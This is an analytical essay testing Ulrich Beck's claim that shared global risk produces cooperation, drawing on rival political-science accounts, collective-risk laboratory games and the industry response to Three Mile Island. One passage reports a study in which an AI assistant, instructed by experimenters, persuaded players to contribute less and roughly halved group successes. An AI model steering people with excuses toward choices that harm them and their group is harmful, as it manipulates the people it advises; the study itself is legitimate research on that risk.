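# Whether Shared Global Risk Makes States and AI Developers Cooperate or Blame One Another

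## Beck's prediction, its critics, and how the cases are judged

A global risk is a possible harm that crosses borders and that no state or firm can prevent alone. Climate change is the standard example. Pandemics and fallout from nuclear accidents are others, and many researchers now include advanced artificial intelligence. When governments and companies recognize such a risk, they can respond by pooling money, information and authority. They can also blame someone abroad, close borders, stockpile supplies and try to stay ahead of their rivals.

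The best-known argument for expecting the joint response comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015). He made his name with *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident, and later extended its argument from single countries to the whole world. He used the term "world risk society" for a world in which dangers made by modern industry and science, and the anticipation of those dangers, shape politics across borders. Beck held that such dangers push states towards cooperation whether or not their governments want it. Many political scientists expect a less friendly response to the same dangers.

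### How Beck gets from industry to cooperation

In industrial society, Beck (2016) wrote, politics centred on the distribution of goods such as health, education and welfare, which the state could organise at home. Risk society adds a distribution of "bads", which flow across territories. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Beck traced these dangers to the successes of modernisation rather than its errors. Better engineering can correct the errors that make a bridge fall down, but a coal-fired power station warms the planet even when it runs exactly as designed, so more competence of the same kind does not remove the danger.

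Beck's lecture *Risk Society's 'Cosmopolitan Moment'* (2008), given during the financial crisis, attributes three properties to these dangers. They are de-localised, because their causes and effects spread beyond any one place. They are incalculable, because scientific research keeps revealing things that nobody knows how to estimate. And nobody can compensate for them afterwards, since no payment can restore a climate that has changed permanently. Governments therefore turn from compensation to prevention, and end up acting against harms that no one has yet proved exist.

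Beck uses "risk" to mean the expectation of a catastrophe. Once that catastrophe happens, the risk is the expectation of the next one. Beck thought people's expectations were what counted politically. He called it irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer than it used to be, because people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act. Mass media do much to shape these expectations, since hardly anyone can observe a failing banking system or a warming ocean directly. Beck took from the American philosopher John Dewey the idea that people stay indifferent to political decisions until they start talking to each other about the consequences. A public forms around those consequences, so Beck reasoned that it would cross borders when they did.

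*Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) describes global risk as an abrupt confrontation with "the apparently excluded other". A government can ignore a distant country's safety rules as long as nothing from that country reaches its own citizens. Once something does, the government depends on the competence and honesty of officials whom its voters never chose and may dislike. The two sides talk because they have to deal with each other, whether or not they are on good terms.

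Beck therefore concluded that nations must "cooperate or fail", in remarks that Egner, Lousley, Winder and colleagues (2011) printed in *Revisiting Risk Society*. He argued that no nation can cope alone, so nations must build new cooperative structures or fail together. In *Cosmopolitanized Nations* (2013), Beck and Daniel Levy, a sociologist at Stony Brook University in New York, developed this idea into a doctrine they called cosmopolitan realism. Under this doctrine, governments still pursue national interests, but they also consider the legitimate interests of others, because that is how they secure their own under global risk. In practice this means repeated rounds of joint self-restraint. Beck and Levy thought the doctrine might appeal most to weaker countries, which could use it to bind the dominant powers in "golden handcuffs", a dense net of mutual obligations. They added that compassion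 for strangers is not enough to bring about cooperation, which is driven by fear for one's own survival.

Beck calls the point at which this happens the cosmopolitan moment, when a shared danger makes people and states treat distant others as partners in one fate. He thought it could work very fast. In the 2008 lecture, he argued that sudden urgency might lead states with sharply conflicting interests to accept binding financial decisions that would be unthinkable in ordinary national politics. One of his historical examples is the Cold War, in which the prospect of nuclear annihilation led hostile blocs to cooperate in new ways. In his view, it also made possible the *Ostpolitik* of Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor who sought better relations with the communist East. Another example is the Holocaust, from which the human rights regime grew. The idea behind that example is that a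 norm can form after it has been violated, because people discover what they will not tolerate by seeing it done or seeing it coming.

These examples show that shared risk can lead states to cooperate, but not how often it does. The nuclear threat that produced Brandt's diplomacy also produced a decades-long arms race, but Beck's account of the Cold War in that lecture includes only the diplomacy.

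### Why nobody is responsible

Beck attributes the failure to deal with plain dangers to organised irresponsibility, in which many actors produce a danger and none can be held to account for it. He arrived at the idea by arguing with Niklas Luhmann, a fellow German sociologist. Luhmann held that modern society consists of separate systems, each of which can deal with a problem only in its own terms: the economy in prices, law in guilt, science in truth, and politics in majorities. On this view, a danger that fits none of these terms goes unnoticed. Beck accepted much of the diagnosis but rejected Luhmann's calm about it. He argued that business, science, law and politics jointly produce global dangers, while each answers only for its own part.

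Beck spoke of responsibility and impunity existing side by side. For example, a chemical plant may poison a river even though the company met the legal limit. The regulator enforced the limit that the legislature had set, and the legislature had relied on scientists who honestly reported what they knew at the time. Each of them had a responsibility, but a court finds none of them guilty.

Beck hoped that global risk would break up this arrangement. He thought that when catastrophe threatens, the public sees companies, ministries and laboratories as suspects rather than trustees, which could open the arrangement to political action. He may be right, but a public looking for suspects wants someone specific to blame, and an official who needs a suspect quickly can name one in another country. Beck gives no reason why the search should end with the right party or lead to a joint remedy.

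### What Beck conceded

Beck distinguished cosmopolitanism from cosmopolitization, which his critics sometimes confuse. Cosmopolitanism is the norm that one ought to recognise others as equal and different. Cosmopolitization is a process that Beck claimed is actually happening, in which people's lives come to depend on distant others, mostly as a side effect, often without anyone noticing and frequently against their will. One of Beck and Levy's examples is a middle-class household that relies on a migrant nanny, and so depends on a foreigner whatever its members think about immigration.

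The fact of shared risk does not guarantee the norm of cooperation, as Beck himself said. In the 2008 lecture he wrote that people trapped together in a space of shared threats may respond in highly conflicting ways, including renationalisation and xenophobia. This was a change from two years earlier, when he allowed only three possible reactions to a risk that people experience as omnipresent: denial, apathy and transformation. A government that takes the danger seriously and responds by shutting others out fits none of these.

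Beck and Levy went further. They compared cosmopolitization to compulsory schooling, which pupils often resist, and expected it to provoke an opposing movement as a matter of course. Levy (2017), in *Risk and the cosmopolitanization of solidarities*, argued that global risks frequently produce both ties across borders and "neo-national" ties. He described neo-nationalism as a politics that looks back to an idealised past and defines itself against outsiders such as migrants, the European Union and cosmopolitan elites. He counted demands for energy independence and revived protectionism among its products. He thought Beck had underestimated how readily national media respond to a risk by rallying around the nation. He also objected to the scheme of Beck's last years, in which the anticipation of catastrophe violates deeply held norms, causing a shock that leads to a social catharsis. Levy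 found this too linear and thought that Beck's term for it, "emancipatory", presupposed a good outcome.

Beck also conceded that a global risk has political force only as long as the mass media keep people aware of it, and this concession matters most for testing the theory. Discussing the financial crisis then under way, he reported that governments had rescued their banks by partial nationalisation, each deciding what it judged best, in discussion with the others "but not really in collaboration or concert with them". This current example went against his prediction, and he said so in the same lecture that announced the cosmopolitan moment.

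This leaves a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that global risks make people in different countries depend on each other. The strong claim is that once people perceive this dependence, it leads states to act together even when that requires some sacrifice. The strong claim is the one worth testing, and the rest of the dispute is easier to follow if one asks which claim each argument supports.

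### Objections, and how far the replies go

The most direct attack on "cooperate or fail" is Heike Egner's essay *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks*, in the 2011 collection. Egner asked why we should suppose that people understand a global danger in the same way. Her example was the Fukushima reactor accident of March 2011. Germany turned sharply against nuclear power, while Sweden, France, the United States and even Japan reacted more mildly. These rich industrial countries share many values, yet they disagreed on whether nuclear energy was a risk worth taking. Egner also asked what "failing" means, and who decides who has failed and by what date, when many people and governments reject the goal of holding warming to two degrees and the damage will fall on them unequally. She thought the imperative optimistic, perhaps naïve, and possibly no more than a German notion.

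Other contributors to *Revisiting Risk Society* gave supporting examples. Gordon Winder, an economic geographer from New Zealand, observed that Chernobyl plays no part in his country's debates about risk, whereas French nuclear tests in the Pacific provoked protests there. Stefania Gallini pointed out that modernisation never produced uniform societies, but left plantations next to family plots and new machines next to old beliefs. She saw no reason to expect a cosmopolitan moment to arrive any more evenly.

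Beck and Levy wrote that people share simultaneous exposure to a risk but can attach different meanings to it. Levy used the contrast between Germany and France after Fukushima to illustrate how national culture shapes the perception of a common event. On this reading, the theory already allows for Egner's evidence.

Defending Beck by appealing to shared exposure saves his weak claim but gives up the mechanism behind his strong one. In his argument, exposure alone does nothing. Anticipation compels action, and it depends on how people interpret the danger. If France and Germany watch the same accident and reach opposite conclusions about what there is to fear, they have no common catastrophe to anticipate and nothing in particular to cooperate on. The better reply would be that perceptions sometimes converge and that the theory applies when they do, but then one has to check whether they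 converged for each danger.

In the same collection, Cheryl Lousley argued that talk of "enforced" cosmopolitanisation neglects power. It makes cooperation sound inevitable and leaves no room for political choices, she argued, although some actors plainly still have the power to produce risks and pass them on to others. She wanted analysts to examine who owns the means of manufacturing global risk. In a response printed alongside, Beck said that theories about how power reproduces itself miss what is new, since global risk upsets the old relations and brings in new players. But his own lectures support much of Lousley's argument. He called the definition of risk a power game in which strong actors maximise risks for others and minimise them for themselves. If he is right, the way a common danger is described to the public, including who caused it, will often already reflect somebody's interests.

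In *World Risk Society and Constructing Cosmopolitan Realities* (2022), Abbas Jong, a social scientist at Humboldt University in Berlin, noted that Beck describes a world of contingent, shifting arrangements that only empirical study can reveal, but analyzes it with general categories fixed in advance. Beck gives no guidance on how to examine a concrete case. He insists that the cosmopolitan moment belongs to particular times and places, yet his concepts do not distinguish one such moment from another or explain why a risk transforms one part of society and leaves another untouched. Jong used the example of COVID-19 to ask whether all the very different national reactions deserve the name "cosmopolitan". He proposed treating world risk society as the general setting in which researchers examine bounded "fields" of social action, a concept he borrowed from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

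In Beck's defence, he knew that his theory lacked a method. He and Levy called for a descriptive theory of the middle range, one that stays close to observable cases, and in 2012 he won a large European grant for empirical work on climate change. His death cut that work short, which is one reason the method is still missing.

The last and most serious objection is that, when a global danger appears, the theory can count both cooperation and hostility to foreigners as support, so it is hard to see what could count against it. The objection rests on the theorists' own statements. Beck wrote that outbreaks of indifference and even hatred also become intelligible as responses to a new collective consciousness that nobody can escape. Beck and Levy held that cosmopolitization enforces its own opposite, and Levy called neo-nationalism a reflex to the reality of cosmopolitan identifications. Each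 of these statements may be sensible about a particular episode, and the problem arises when they are combined in a general theory.

Beck and Levy seem to have taken this seriously. They called for conditions in which researchers could test the theory empirically, and for openness to finding its expectations false. They even raised the possibility that scholars of cosmopolitanism would end up like the early Marxists, who set out to explain a coming revolution and ended up with a good theory of why it had not come. The passage is unusually candid, but it does not include a design for the test.

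Beck's theory should be tested on its strong claim, that states act together when they perceive a common danger. A nationalist backlash is evidence against this claim, at least if backlash is the usual result and joint action the exception. It is not evidence against the weak claim, that interdependence is growing, because both can happen at once. Several cases in which governments plainly saw the same danger, said so, and then took no joint action that required real sacrifice would be evidence against Beck.

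### The rival expectation

Scholars of international relations and government have proposed three reasons why a common danger might fail to produce cooperation. All three start from self-interest, as Beck's realism does, but they differ from Beck on which actions serve it.

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts against a danger without contributing. In an invented example, ten equal states face the same danger, and a state that adopts a safety measure gives up 5 units and lowers every state's expected loss by 1. If one state adopts the measure, the ten together gain 10 for the 5 given up, but the adopter gets back only 1 and ends up 4 worse off. If all ten adopt it, each ends up 5 better off, but a state that leaves it to the other nine ends up 9 better off. So no state adopts it. The same problem arises whenever a state must give up more than it gains from a measure, but less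 than all the states gain together. If there are *n* states, the adopter gives up *c*, and each state gains *b*, this happens when *b* < *c* < *nb*.

Beck's imperative, "cooperate or fail", is true of the ten states as a group but not of each state, because any one of them can decline to cooperate and still avoid failure if the others carry on. It is true of each state only when every state's contribution is needed to prevent disaster. Some dangers may be like this, but a danger that grows by small additions from many sources is not. For that kind of danger, the imperative must be backed by something else, such as a treaty that punishes states that stay out.

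Concern for relative gains is a different obstacle. Realist scholars of international relations start from the premise that no authority stands above states to protect them from one another. A government in that position considers how much its rival will gain from an agreement as well as how much it will gain itself. Suppose a safety agreement is worth 10 to one country and 15 to another. The first may refuse, even though both would gain, if it fears that the second will turn the extra 5 into a military or commercial advantage. Unlike a free rider, which is glad when others cooperate without it, a state that worries about relative gains may prefer that no one cooperates at all. This worry is strongest when the dangerous technology is also a source of power.

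The third reason is domestic politics. Researchers on blame avoidance start from the observation that voters tend to punish officials more for losses than they reward them for gains of the same size. Officials who expect a loss therefore try to avoid being blamed for it. They deny the harm, hand the decision to an agency that can take the criticism, or engage in blame-shifting, which means presenting another actor as the cause of a harm in order to reduce one's own responsibility. Foreigners are convenient targets because they can't vote in the country where the accusation is made. Blame-shifting also hinders joint efforts, because a government that expects to be accused has a reason to withhold its data, which are usually what the others need first.

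Much of this follows from Beck's own premises. He held that the causal chains behind global risks are so long that nobody can assign causes reliably. If so, almost any accusation will sound plausible to an audience that wants to believe it. He also observed that politicians suffer more politically for doing too little than for overreacting, which gives them a reason to shut a border or ban an export where voters can see it.

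The two sides do disagree, though, about how a growing danger affects blame. Beck suggested that as a danger grows, people become more willing to forgive those who helped cause it, because they increasingly need their help. Research on blame avoidance suggests the opposite, because officials have more to gain from shifting blame when the loss is larger.

The rival expectation must be stated as precisely as Beck's. Its proponents accept that states sometimes cooperate, and they explain this by saying that the parties are few, deal with each other repeatedly, can monitor one another, or include one large enough to benefit even if it pays for the whole effort itself. An account that can explain every treaty and every failure after the event is no more testable than a theory that counts nationalism as confirmation.

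### Four questions for every case

What is needed, then, is a set of questions whose answers could embarrass either side. Four will do.

1. Did the parties perceive the danger in common?
2. Who blamed whom?
3. What costly cooperation followed?
4. What defensive competition followed?

The question about perception comes first because Beck's mechanism cannot start until governments or companies perceive the danger. Exposure to it is not enough, as Egner's example shows. The evidence has to be what they said and did about the danger while the outcome was still undecided, and it helps if they described the same harm and the same cause. If they did not, a failure to cooperate is evidence against Beck's optimism about how easily perceptions converge, but it does not test his prediction about what happens once they converge.

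Cases of blame need careful judgment because accusations can be true. If a factory in one country poisons another country's water, saying so is accurate and may be the first step towards stopping it. Blame-shifting is distinguished by its purpose, which is hard to observe and has to be inferred from signs: the accuser leaves out its own part, makes the charge before any inquiry could have supported it, or drops it once domestic pressure has passed. The source also matters, since a finding by an independent commission carries more weight than the same words from a minister facing an election.

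Costly cooperation is joint action in which a party gives up money, freedom of action or secrecy. A statement of concern does not qualify, however many governments sign it. Nor does a promise to stop something the signatory had already stopped, so the comparison has to be with what the party would have done on its own. Beck's strong claim depends on whether shared risk produces cooperation of this kind. His admission about the media adds a testable prediction that joint action should cluster while public attention is high and weaken as it fades. Institutions that keep working for decades after attention has faded would go beyond his prediction and need some further explanation.

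Defensive competition covers measures that protect one actor from a shared danger or a rival at others' expense, such as export bans, hoarding or racing ahead. A country that raises its own sea walls is not engaging in it, because the walls harm nobody. A country that buys up the world's supply of a medicine is, and a company that cuts short its safety testing because a competitor is about to launch may be too.

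A government can sign an agreement to share and forbid its firms to export in the same month, so finding that it cooperated does not settle whether it also competed. When it does both, it matters which took more money, which came first, and whether the agreement ended the export ban or left it in place. Motive also matters. If a state accepts a burdensome rule mainly because the rule will hurt its competitors more, the cooperation is real and may well save lives, but the cosmopolitan moment does little to explain it.

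## Laboratory games in which a group faces a common loss

Researchers have tested Beck's claim on a small scale by giving students real money and exposing them to a shared danger. The experimenter tells every player what the danger is and how likely it is, so they all perceive the same danger. The amount they then pay to avert it, in euros, measures how much they cooperate at a cost to themselves.

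### Six players and a target of 120 euros

Most of these experiments derive from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), by the German biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Each player in a group of six started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, anonymously and without talking to the others. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all. The chance varied by group, and the players knew it from the start.

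A player who pays a fair share of €20 is certain to keep the other €20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays, each player keeps, on average, €4 of the original €40 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle risk and €36 at the lowest.

| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
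| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Not all of these failures are evidence against cooperation. At a 10 per cent risk, the players were better off ignoring the danger. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying had the same average return, although a cautious player would prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing. Joint action brought a large gain only in the 90 per cent game, where half the groups still failed.

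The groups that failed missed the target narrowly, which suggests that the players wanted to succeed but relied too much on one another. If one player pays nothing, the other five can still save the group by paying €24 each. They would each keep €16, which is better than the expected €4 from paying nothing and letting the group fail. So each player has a reason to hold back and see whether the others will make up the difference. If the account holds €106 before the last round, six payments of €2 bring it to only €118, and the group is no safer than if it had paid nothing. At least one player has to pay €4 to reach the target, and each would prefer that another player did.

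*Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in Brussels that repeated the 90 per cent game without mentioning climate change. Eight of twelve groups succeeded, typically in the last round, and the other four came very close. Only 11 of the 72 players paid the obvious 2 units in every round. It would therefore have been hard to tell from the payments whether someone was free riding or meant to pay later.

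### Unequal players, promises and fines

Governments can talk to each other, and some are richer than others. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) added both conditions to the game. The researchers recruited 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and ran four versions with ten groups each, all at a 50 per cent risk. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In two versions it paid €2 a round for each player. In the other two it paid €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so "poor" players entered the fourth round with €28 and "rich" ones with €40. The rich players had so far paid nothing towards the target, which made them roughly like countries that grew wealthy by emitting carbon dioxide.

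Without communication, 5 of the 10 equal groups reached the target, but only 2 of the 10 unequal groups did. In two other versions of the game, one equal and one unequal, players announced after the third and seventh rounds how much they intended to pay. These pledges were not binding, yet 7 of 10 equal groups and 6 of 10 unequal groups reached the target. On average, players paid very nearly what they had pledged.

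Five groups in ten succeeded, compared with one in ten in Milinski's experiment at the same risk, probably because of the compulsory rounds. After three of them, a player in an equal group expects €17 if everyone stops paying and keeps €20 if everyone continues at €2 a round, so players now gain if they all continue.

When players are unequal, equal payments benefit only the rich half of the group. If all six go on paying €2 a round, a rich player ends up with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player ends up with €14, the same as he could expect if nobody paid. The rich can solve the problem by paying more, up to a total of €20 each before they are worse off than if nobody had paid. In successful groups, rich and poor players had each paid about €20 by the end. In the groups that failed, the rich had paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17, of which the computer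 had taken €12.

Rich players in successful groups also gave more at the start, averaging €3.17 in the fourth round against €2.06 in failing groups. Tavoni and colleagues concluded that early leadership by the rich is decisive. It may be, but the rich players chose how much to give, so the successful groups may just have had more willing members. The effect of promises is also less certain than the paper's word "dramatically" implies. With ten groups per version, a rise from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard, even on a one-sided test.

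After the game, the experimenters asked whether the rich players should have contributed more in the rounds that players controlled. Ninety per cent of the poor players said yes, compared with 62 per cent of the rich. All the players had faced the same danger under the same rules, and chance alone had made them rich or poor a few minutes earlier. Their disagreement is the closest the game comes to a quarrel over responsibility.

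*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment, found that messages about mood and prospects helped willing players keep contributing when their group fell behind, but did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders.

Fines can get those players to contribute more, at least if the fines are nearly certain. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, ran a similar game with 720 students at Wenzhou University in China, mostly at a 50 per cent risk of loss. Each player started with 20 units, and the group needed an average of 10 from each. Without fines, players contributed an average of 7.6 units in pairs, 4.8 in groups of five and 4.0 in groups of ten. The groups of five succeeded about as rarely as Milinski's groups of six had at the same risk.

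Jiang and colleagues then fined players 3 units for each round in which they paid nothing, with a probability that varied between groups. At this risk, paying and not paying have the same expected payoff, so even a small chance of a fine should make paying the better choice. But fines had little effect on behaviour unless their probability exceeded about 80 per cent, because free riders underestimated their chances of being fined. When the fine was certain, every ten-player group reached the target, though the whole experiment included only 16 groups of that size. The experimenters imposed the fines, but states have no comparable authority above them.

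### Why an unknown threshold undoes cooperation

In all the games so far, the players know exactly how much the group must contribute to avoid the loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, two economists at Columbia University, tested what happens when players don't know the amount. They divided 400 Magdeburg students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, whoever had bought it. But if the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players also received a separate €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

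In the simplest version, the group needs exactly 150 chips. If nine players buy 15 each, the tenth can complete the total with ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6. If she buys none, she saves the €6 and forgoes the €0.75 her chips would have earned, so she gains €5.25. But the group then has only 135 chips, and she loses €15. She would also lose the €15 if she bought 14 chips, because 149 don't prevent the loss. If she expects the others to buy nothing, she should keep her money, because even 20 chips from her wouldn't prevent the loss.

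This is a coordination problem. Each player wants to pay if enough others do, but it is hard to be sure that they will. Promises help because nobody gains by breaking them.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not change the player's choice. In another version of the game, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20 after the players had paid. Even a €10 loss is larger than the €5.25 she could save, and the group's safety still depends on every chip.

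The incentives are different when the loss is €15 but the group may need any number of chips from 100 to 200, all equally likely. The group is certain to avoid the loss only if all ten players buy 20 chips each. Suppose nine of them do. If the tenth leaves out one expensive chip, she saves €1 and forgoes €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. The group now has 199 chips, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 1 per cent. This adds €0.15 to her expected loss, which is less than she gains, so she leaves the chip out. The same calculation applies to each of her other expensive chips. If she leaves out all ten, she can expect to end up with €18, instead of the €10 she would have had by paying in full.

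The other nine can do the same arithmetic. Once they all leave out their expensive chips, the group is down to 100 and disaster is certain. Then even the cheap chips aren't worth buying, since each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. In theory, everybody buys nothing and loses €4, although each could have gained €10.

This is a free-riding problem, which economists call a prisoners' dilemma. Each player gains by withholding the expensive chips whatever the others do, so a player who promised to buy them would gain by breaking the promise. The danger is no less serious than before, and everyone still understands it, but a single contribution no longer decides whether the group avoids disaster. It only improves the odds slightly, and one player bears the expense while everyone benefits.

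The students behaved much as the theory predicts. When they knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that faced a loss of uncertain size. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When they didn't know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four reduced its probability only to between 80 and 93 per cent, and all four suffered the loss when the wheel was spun.

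The argument also shows how uncertain the threshold can be before players stop buying expensive chips. Let *X* be the loss, *c* the price of an expensive chip, *b* what a chip returns to its buyer, and *R* the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. Buying one fewer chip saves *c* − *b* but raises the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which adds *X*/*R* to the expected loss. A player therefore keeps buying only if *X*/*R* is at least *c* − *b*, so *R* can be at most *X*/(*c* − *b*). Here that limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

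In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line by trying three narrower ranges and adding the findings to their earlier results. Ten groups of ten people played each version.

| Chips needed | Average bought by a group | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 groups avoided the loss |
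| 145–155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 groups were safe; 6 had a 30–80% chance of safety |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 55% | No group had any chance |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 46% | No group had any chance |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 18% | 1 group had a 7% chance |

When the range widened from 10 chips to 20, groups went from succeeding often to always failing. As the range grew, players also proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips in the widest range against 152 when they knew the threshold, but they bought about half as many. In a questionnaire, they said that with a wide range they made proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Their proposals alone would have suggested that uncertainty made them more ambitious. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same gap between goals and conduct in real climate pledges.

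Beck named incalculability as one of the properties that make global risks politically powerful. These results show that its effect on cooperation depends on what is unknown. People can cooperate well without knowing how bad a disaster will be, but they do badly when they don't know how much effort will prevent it, as is the case for most global risks.

However, contributions never fell to the zero that theory predicts. Many players bought exactly their ten cheap chips, so even hopeless groups contributed something. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) notes that groups facing an uncertain threshold also contribute more than groups facing no threshold. The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss as well as the range of possible thresholds. By the formula, a loss of €95 would have made full payment worthwhile even with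 a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. A large enough loss could in principle keep everyone paying, but these experiments kept the average loss at €15, so they do not show whether people would respond that way.

### An uncertain deadline and an AI adviser

Uncertainty about when the game will end seems to do less damage. In the Brussels experiment, every group needed 120 units, but some did not know which round would be the last. In one version, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round from the eighth onward. In another, it had a one-in-five chance from the sixth onward. The average length was ten rounds in every version. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when the end was fixed, 9 of 14 with the smaller uncertainty, and 7 of 15 with the larger. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

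Players did pay earlier, and successful groups reached the target by about the eighth round. They also shared the cost less evenly. In successful groups with a fixed end, 21 of 48 players paid exactly half their money, compared with 8 of 42 when the end was most uncertain. In successful groups facing an uncertain end, players tended to pay more after the others had paid more, a pattern Fernández Domingos and colleagues compare to tit for tat. An unknown deadline probably does less harm than an unknown threshold because a group can avoid the uncertainty by paying early. The required sum stays the same, so the last contribution needed to reach it is still decisive.

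Other people and software can also influence players' decisions. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people online to play in groups of about five. Each of the five rounds was a separate game in which each player received 10 tokens. If a group contributed less than an average of 6 tokens per member, players had an 80 per cent chance of losing that round's earnings. Some players chatted with an AI assistant after choosing a contribution and could then revise it. The experimenters had instructed the assistant either to encourage higher contributions or to encourage lower ones with arguments that excuse people for contributing less.

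Groups with no assistant arguing for higher or lower payments reached the target in an average of 3.75 of the five rounds. Groups with an assistant that argued for paying more reached it in 4.29 rounds, or 4.20 if the assistant tailored its arguments to the player's attitude to sharing. An assistant that argued for paying less reduced the average to 2.54, or 2.04 with tailored arguments. The arguments for paying more lost their effect after the first round, while those for paying less worked throughout the game. Tailored arguments for paying less reduced average contributions only from 6.30 tokens to 5.41, but this cut successes by almost half because groups had been clearing the target by a small margin.

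Møller and colleagues take this as a sign that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation, but their design makes it hard to be sure. Groups that already succeed three times out of four have more room to get worse than to get better. The selfish assistant also asked for bigger changes, typically two or three tokens fewer, while the cooperative one usually suggested a single token more. Still, the result fits the rival expectation in one respect, because it shows that a moderately persuasive excuse can do a lot of harm when a target leaves little margin.

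### From students to governments

The games show that a shared danger, even when fully understood, is not enough for cooperation. Groups facing the same loss did well or badly depending on what they knew about the threshold, whether they could exchange promises, and how equal they were. That counts against the simplest version of Beck's strong claim. The games do not show that governments would do worse than students, because governments can negotiate for years and write penalties into a treaty, as Barrett and Dannenberg recommend.

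Other differences make cooperation harder for governments. Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation declines as groups get larger, and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated than his game. Cooperation did decline with size in the Wenzhou groups without fines, but Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten did very well when they knew the threshold and could make pledges. Tavoni and colleagues add that climate change does much of its damage gradually and hurts some countries more than others, whereas their students all stood to lose their savings at the same moment.

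The players also had nobody to blame, because they were anonymous, the computer reported every contribution truthfully, and the experimenter had created the danger. They could not hide data, accuse a foreigner or dispute whose past conduct had caused the problem. The rich and poor players in Magdeburg disagreed about fairness only in a questionnaire, when their answers could no longer affect the outcome.

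The students also spent their own windfall and answered to no one for it, whereas a minister spends public money and may lose office for having paid more than a neighbouring country did. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came a little closer to the minister's situation by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, though a group of three students is a poor substitute for an electorate.

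The games also lack rivalry over relative position. Students can't use the money they keep against one another after the session. Møller and colleagues tested their participants for a competitive outlook, meaning a consistent preference for getting more than others, and classed none of them as competitive. A player who cared only about finishing ahead would be indifferent between everyone keeping €20 and everyone losing everything.

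## Nuclear accidents: Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Unlike a player in a laboratory game, the owner of a nuclear reactor can hide what went wrong, or blame a supplier, its own staff or a foreign government. The accidents at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, show what people did when they had those choices. Companies under a single government shared the danger at Three Mile Island, and states shared it at Chernobyl.

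### American utilities after March 1979

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the second Three Mile Island reactor and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, and it had no detectable effect on health. A valve had stuck in the same way eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but recovered in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote memos about the danger, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

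By December 1979, the utilities that ran U.S. reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and pass on warnings. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) attributes their commitment to recognizing that each utility's actions affect all the others.

The threat was partly political, since voters who lose faith in nuclear power rarely distinguish well-run plants from badly run ones. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which treated nuclear power as an example for the oil industry, wrote in 2011 that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. The threat was also financial. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all large reactors must help pay if claims from an accident exceed the operator's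 own insurance. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the utilities acted so fast. The claims from Three Mile Island never grew large enough to trigger these payments, so the utilities' financial risk came from a future accident.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of how the industry changed, Joseph Rees called the result communitarian regulation and judged it a surprising success. The surprise is reasonable, because shared exposure gave each utility a reason to care how the others ran their plants but did not stop it from free riding by skimping on its own training.

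### How the institute gets its way

The institute has no legal authority over utilities, as the audit office of the US Congress noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 1991). It influences them first by inspecting their plants. Its evaluation teams include both its own staff and engineers on loan from other utilities, which lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The teams compare a plant's performance with objectives that often go beyond federal requirements, and the institute grades the plant from 1, the best, to 4. Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

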